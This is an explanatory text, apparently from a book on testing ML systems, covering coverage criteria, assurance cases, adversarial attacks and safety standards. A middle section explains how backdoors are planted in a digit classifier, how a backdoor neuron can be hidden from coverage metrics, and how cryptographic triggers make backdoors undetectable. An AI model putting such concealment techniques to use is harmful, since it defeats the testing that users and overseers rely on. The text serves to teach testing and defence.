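A test generator can help show that a failure exists, how often failures happen, or how many kinds there are. Suppose the digit classifier misreads 20 of 1,000 digits from ordinary mail, so the estimate of θ is 0.02. A gradient attack then finds altered copies that the classifier misreads for 931 of the 980 digits it had read correctly. The attack's success rate is 95%, but the classifier will still misread only about 2% of the digits in ordinary mail, because ordinary mail does not contain such copies.

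The developer now adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of 64 shades before the network processes the picture. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded shade, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose which way to change the pixels. The attack's success rate drops from 95% to zero, which shows only that this search no longer works. If the attack had been changing pixels by five of the original 256 shades, the same changes would still shift nearly every pixel to a different rounded shade, so most of the 931 failing copies should still fail. An attacker who computes the gradient without the rounding step will find them again.

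All 931 copies may also come from one weakness, while the 20 misread digits from the mail have several causes. A developer who looked only at the number of failures might therefore work on the wrong problem first.

A hybrid of random and systematic testing is the best choice when nobody knows how rare the failures are. Böhme and Paul's version starts with random tests and records how long each new cell takes to appear. It switches to systematic tests when the expected wait for the next new cell exceeds c, the time one systematic test takes, measured in random tests. With 1,000 equal cells and c = 5, it switches after reaching about 800 cells, because only one random test in five then reaches a new one. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both.

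The same reasoning applies to the time needed to train a failure predictor for an agent. In the driving task, a random run took about ten seconds and training the predictor took five minutes, or about as long as 30 runs. If more than about 3% of runs failed, random testing would on average find a failure before the predictor was ready. The actual failure rate was one in a thousand, so testing with the predictor was far quicker.

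Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing and predictor-guided testing side by side to estimate the failure probability θ. If the random runs produce several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those runs. Otherwise, the tester uses the predictor-guided estimate. In the worst case, this takes twice as many runs as random testing alone.

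## What a coverage figure can and cannot establish

Whichever method generates the tests, the people who approve a system may see only one sentence about them: the suite reached 95% coverage and every test passed. To conclude from this that the system is safe to use, they have to accept five premises:

1. The coverage units include everything that matters for safety.
2. If a test of a unit passes, the rest of that unit works too.
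3. The oracle judged every output correctly.
4. The system will meet the same conditions in use as in the tests.
5. Users get the same system that the testers ran.

Richard and colleagues call this kind of reasoning an *assurance case*. It has a claim (the system is safe), evidence (the coverage and the passing tests) and an argument that connects them (the premises). They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that agents mainly weaken the argument. A developer can run every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

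If each of the five premises had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The system may be safe even if one of them is false, but the test report would not be a good reason to think so. The untested 5% of units also matters, because in a system of 200 units that is ten units, which could account for 0.1% of use or for 40%.

### Objections and replies

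A list of units can omit the feature that causes the failures, as in the earlier scanner example. Developers can respond by making the system refuse any input outside the list. For example, a developer who has tested a driverless car only by day and in dry weather can program it not to drive at night or in the rain. Richard and colleagues think that, if the methods mature, testers can support narrow claims of this kind, about limited conditions and rules that software enforces while an agent runs. However, the system must be able to detect when an input is outside the list. A car can have a rain sensor, but developers who haven't thought of scanners won't program a classifier to refuse pictures from an unfamiliar one.

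A passing test is good evidence about its whole unit only if the unit is homogeneous. The Heartbleed fault of 2014, in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was in a unit that was not homogeneous. Another computer could send a server a short message, state that it was much longer, and request it back. The server did not check the stated length, so it also returned whatever lay next to the message in its memory, possibly passwords or private keys. Groce and colleagues point out that tests can run the faulty line and all the code around it any number of times without exposing the fault, as long as each test message states its true length.

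Testers can run many random tests in each unit. If 299 tests in a unit all pass, the unit's failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, so 200 units would take 59,800 tests. Testers then have a measured bound on each unit's failure rate instead of an assumption, but rare failures are still possible. A random sample of honest messages, however large, would also contain no false lengths.

Even a test with a false length reveals Heartbleed only if the oracle detects that the server has read too much memory. An oracle that checks only for crashes would probably miss it. Testers can check an oracle by planting faults and counting how many it catches, which Groce and colleagues count among the strengths of mutation analysis. If the oracle catches 45 of 50 planted faults, the tester knows that it misses some, but the 90% rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. Groce and colleagues doubt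 that mutation analysis would have helped with Heartbleed. Huo and colleagues cite a finding that only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects concern security, performance and similar qualities, so an agent could pass most of its tests while leaking data.

Tests chosen for coverage also differ from ordinary use, because they include rare cases as often as common ones. Testers can correct for this if the units do not overlap and the tests in each unit are a random sample of what users send there. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

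θ = Σ (share of use in unit i) × (failure rate in unit i).

In the earlier example of schools adopting the digit classifier, a tester who had measured failure rates separately for adults' and children's digits could have calculated the new θ without new tests. A single random sample of the original traffic would have contained too few children's digits for that. The formula fails if use changes within a unit, for example because the new pupils are much younger. This is more likely with agents, which may gain new tools or subagents after approval.

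Finally, the system may change through retraining, a new prompt or an update from the model's supplier. If the test suite and oracle are automatic, developers can rerun every test on each new version. Rerunning the tests for each version is not enough for an agent whose memories change its behaviour between versions. Richard and colleagues suggest stating in advance when test evidence expires, making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and monitoring the agent in use. The decision to keep using the agent then has to be renewed as conditions change.

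### A network with a secret trigger

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave whenever the input contains a certain trigger. Usman and colleagues planted one in a digit classifier by adding a white square to the bottom right corner of 600 of its 60,000 training pictures. The network learned to classify any digit with the square as a 7. It classified 98.6% of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 10.4% of those with the square, roughly the share of digits that are 7s.

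A suite of 1,000 ordinary digits, none with the square, reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. The suite would have left uncovered any neuron that stays at zero until the square appears, but a network can recognise the square without such a neuron.

Suppose that the square has nine pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let s be their total. The corner of most ordinary pictures is black, so s is 0, while the white square gives an s of 9. A neuron that computes ReLU(s − 8) would be 0 for ordinary pictures and 1 for the trigger. (Most networks add a constant, such as the −8 here, to each neuron's sum.) Someone who wants to hide the backdoor can replace this neuron with two others:

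G = ReLU(s + 1)
H = ReLU(8 − s)

| Corner of the picture | s | G | H | G + H − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Grey smudge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| White square | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last layer then adds 100 × (G + H − 9) to the score for 7. This changes nothing when s is at most 8, but it makes the network output 7 when the square is present. A single ordinary picture raises both neurons' activations above zero, so both count as covered even though the backdoor has never been active.

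A stricter criterion such as strong activation coverage would list G's high activations as uncovered, because G stays close to 1 on ordinary pictures. But that entry would not stand out. When Usman and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary digits through LeNet-1, more than 99% of such high activations were uncovered.

Usman and colleagues then replaced up to 10% of the pictures in the suite with pictures that contained the trigger square. Boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, multisection coverage and one version of top-k coverage rose. All versions of neuron coverage and of the criteria based on MC/DC stayed about the same or fell. Accuracy on the suite fell from 98.5% to 89.6%, so a tester who has labelled pictures with the square could notice the problem without measuring coverage.

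Measurements inside the network may be more useful for finding an unknown trigger. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) describes a fuzzer that follows paths through the neurons. The fuzzer detected backdoors with triggers of many sizes, including some larger than 13 by 13 pixels that other detection methods missed. This is encouraging for ordinary backdoors, but a trainer who uses cryptography can make the trigger much harder to find.

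### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with a trigger based on a checksum. To build a similar trigger for the digit classifier, the trainer could divide the 784 pixels into 64 groups and add up the shades in each group, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The trainer then secretly chooses odd or even for each group, and the backdoor opens only if all 64 totals match those choices.

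Any given picture has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, of matching a randomly chosen pattern. At a billion random tests per second, the first match would take almost 600 years on average. But someone who knows the pattern can make any picture match by changing at most 64 pixels by one shade each.

The weakness of this version is that anybody who examines the network can read the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a *digital signature*. The trainer keeps a private key that can produce signatures, and the network contains only a public key that can check them. Their results depend on what the tester can see:

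- **The tester can only run the model.** If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert), a trainer can put such a backdoor into any model. No efficient algorithm that only submits inputs and reads outputs can then distinguish the altered model from the original, except with negligible probability. Even with a full description of the altered model, nobody without the private key can efficiently find an input on which the two differ. However, the description may reveal that there is a backdoor.
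- **The tester can also read all the weights and the training data.** Here Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. In one type, called random Fourier features, the hidden units compute cosines with random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. The other type uses ReLU units with random weights, and its proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. In both cases the trainer follows the normal procedure but tampers with the random numbers.

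An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A practical coverage tool is efficient in this sense. If its figures differed noticeably between clean and backdoored networks, they could be used to detect the backdoor, which the proofs rule out. For the two simple types of network, this applies to every coverage criterion that a tester could feasibly compute, including future ones.

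For other networks, the signature check might still appear in a coverage report as a unit that no test has reached. The tester could not find an input that reaches it, but also could not exclude it as unreachable, because the trainer can construct such an input.

These are serious limits on testing, but they do not mean that existing networks contain backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results for a tester who can read the weights a proof of concept, and those results do not cover networks whose layers are all trained, such as transformers. The attack also requires a dishonest trainer. A client could rule out the tampering by supplying the random numbers and verifying the training computation, although verification requires much more work than the training itself.

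Another defence is to add random noise to each input several times and average the outputs. This protects against triggers that change the input much less than the noise does. But a trainer who knows the noise level can plant a trigger that needs larger changes, and adding more noise to counter this makes the network less accurate. Further training may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into an equivalent one that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

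Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is more limited. If training can learn the trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples from the same distribution can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attacker and the defender succeeded with an easy secret rule, and neither succeeded with a cryptographically hard one.

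Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which a test suite of ordinary pictures does not contain, whatever its coverage.

### Conclusions that coverage does support

A coverage report shows which units the tests have not exercised, and this can expose serious faults. In Apple's iOS, someone had accidentally duplicated a line, "goto fail", in the code that checks the identity of a website. The second copy always made the program skip the final check and report success. Since no test could have run the skipped line, any report of statement coverage would have listed it as uncovered. Groce and colleagues suspect that the developers might have ignored it anyway, because the case is difficult to test and hardly anyone insists on 100% statement coverage.

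An uncovered unit is harder to interpret in a neural network. Usman and colleagues found a neuron that no test activated. They noted that either the tests were inadequate or the network did not need the neuron. Determining which is true requires further investigation.

A fall in coverage between versions is another useful warning. Suppose a suite covers 380 of a program's 400 branches, or 95%. If a new version adds 50 branches and the suite reaches only five of them, coverage drops to 86%, and the report lists 45 new untested branches. But if the developers instead delete 100 branches that the tests had covered, coverage drops to 93% without any new gap. Testers therefore need to compare the lists of uncovered branches as well as the percentages. Retraining can change neuron coverage just by rescaling the activations. Coverage of input features is easier to compare, because the features stay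 the same when the network changes.

A list of units also lets other people criticise what the tests leave out. An outsider can hardly tell what is missing from a report that a driverless car passed 10,000 simulated tests. But if the developer publishes the earlier grid of roads, light, weather, surfaces and events, the outsider can ask why it omits speed, or why it includes only one event at a time.

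The developer could then make a narrower claim: "This version passed 30 random tests for each of the 142 possible pairs of conditions on the list." For each pair, those results put the failure rate under the test conditions below 9.5% with 95% confidence. This is far from showing that the car is safe, but readers can see what the developer has tested and where the evidence is weak.

### What standards ask for

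DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, grades programs by how much harm a failure could do. It calls for MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic, decision coverage one level down, and statement coverage one level below that. These criteria apply to code, not to a network's weights. Groce and colleagues describe MC/DC as a condition for approval by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Engineers derive the tests from the program's requirements and use coverage to find code those tests missed.

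The international standards bodies ISO and IEC list six coverage measures for neural networks in technical report TR 29119-11 (ISO/IEC, 2020): neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. Like other technical reports of this kind, it gives information and makes none of the measures compulsory. Its latest review closed in March 2026, and it remains in publication.

Johner Institute's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software* criticises the technical report for giving each coverage measure only a couple of sentences and not explaining how valid the measures are. It also objects to counting a neuron as active whenever its output is above zero. That may suit ReLU, but the output of another common function, the sigmoid, is always above zero, so a single test would count every sigmoid neuron as active.

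In November 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 42119-2, a technical specification that contains requirements as well as guidance. It applies the general software testing standards to AI, and developers using it choose their testing methods according to the system's risks. According to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), it also explains how to use established coverage measures for AI. Developers may therefore choose coverage as one of their methods, and the appropriate amount depends on the risk.

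For road vehicles, ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC for the code of the most safety-critical functions. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument, in which a coverage figure could be one piece of evidence. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation regulator EASA asks developers to show that their data are complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate, which is a form of input coverage.
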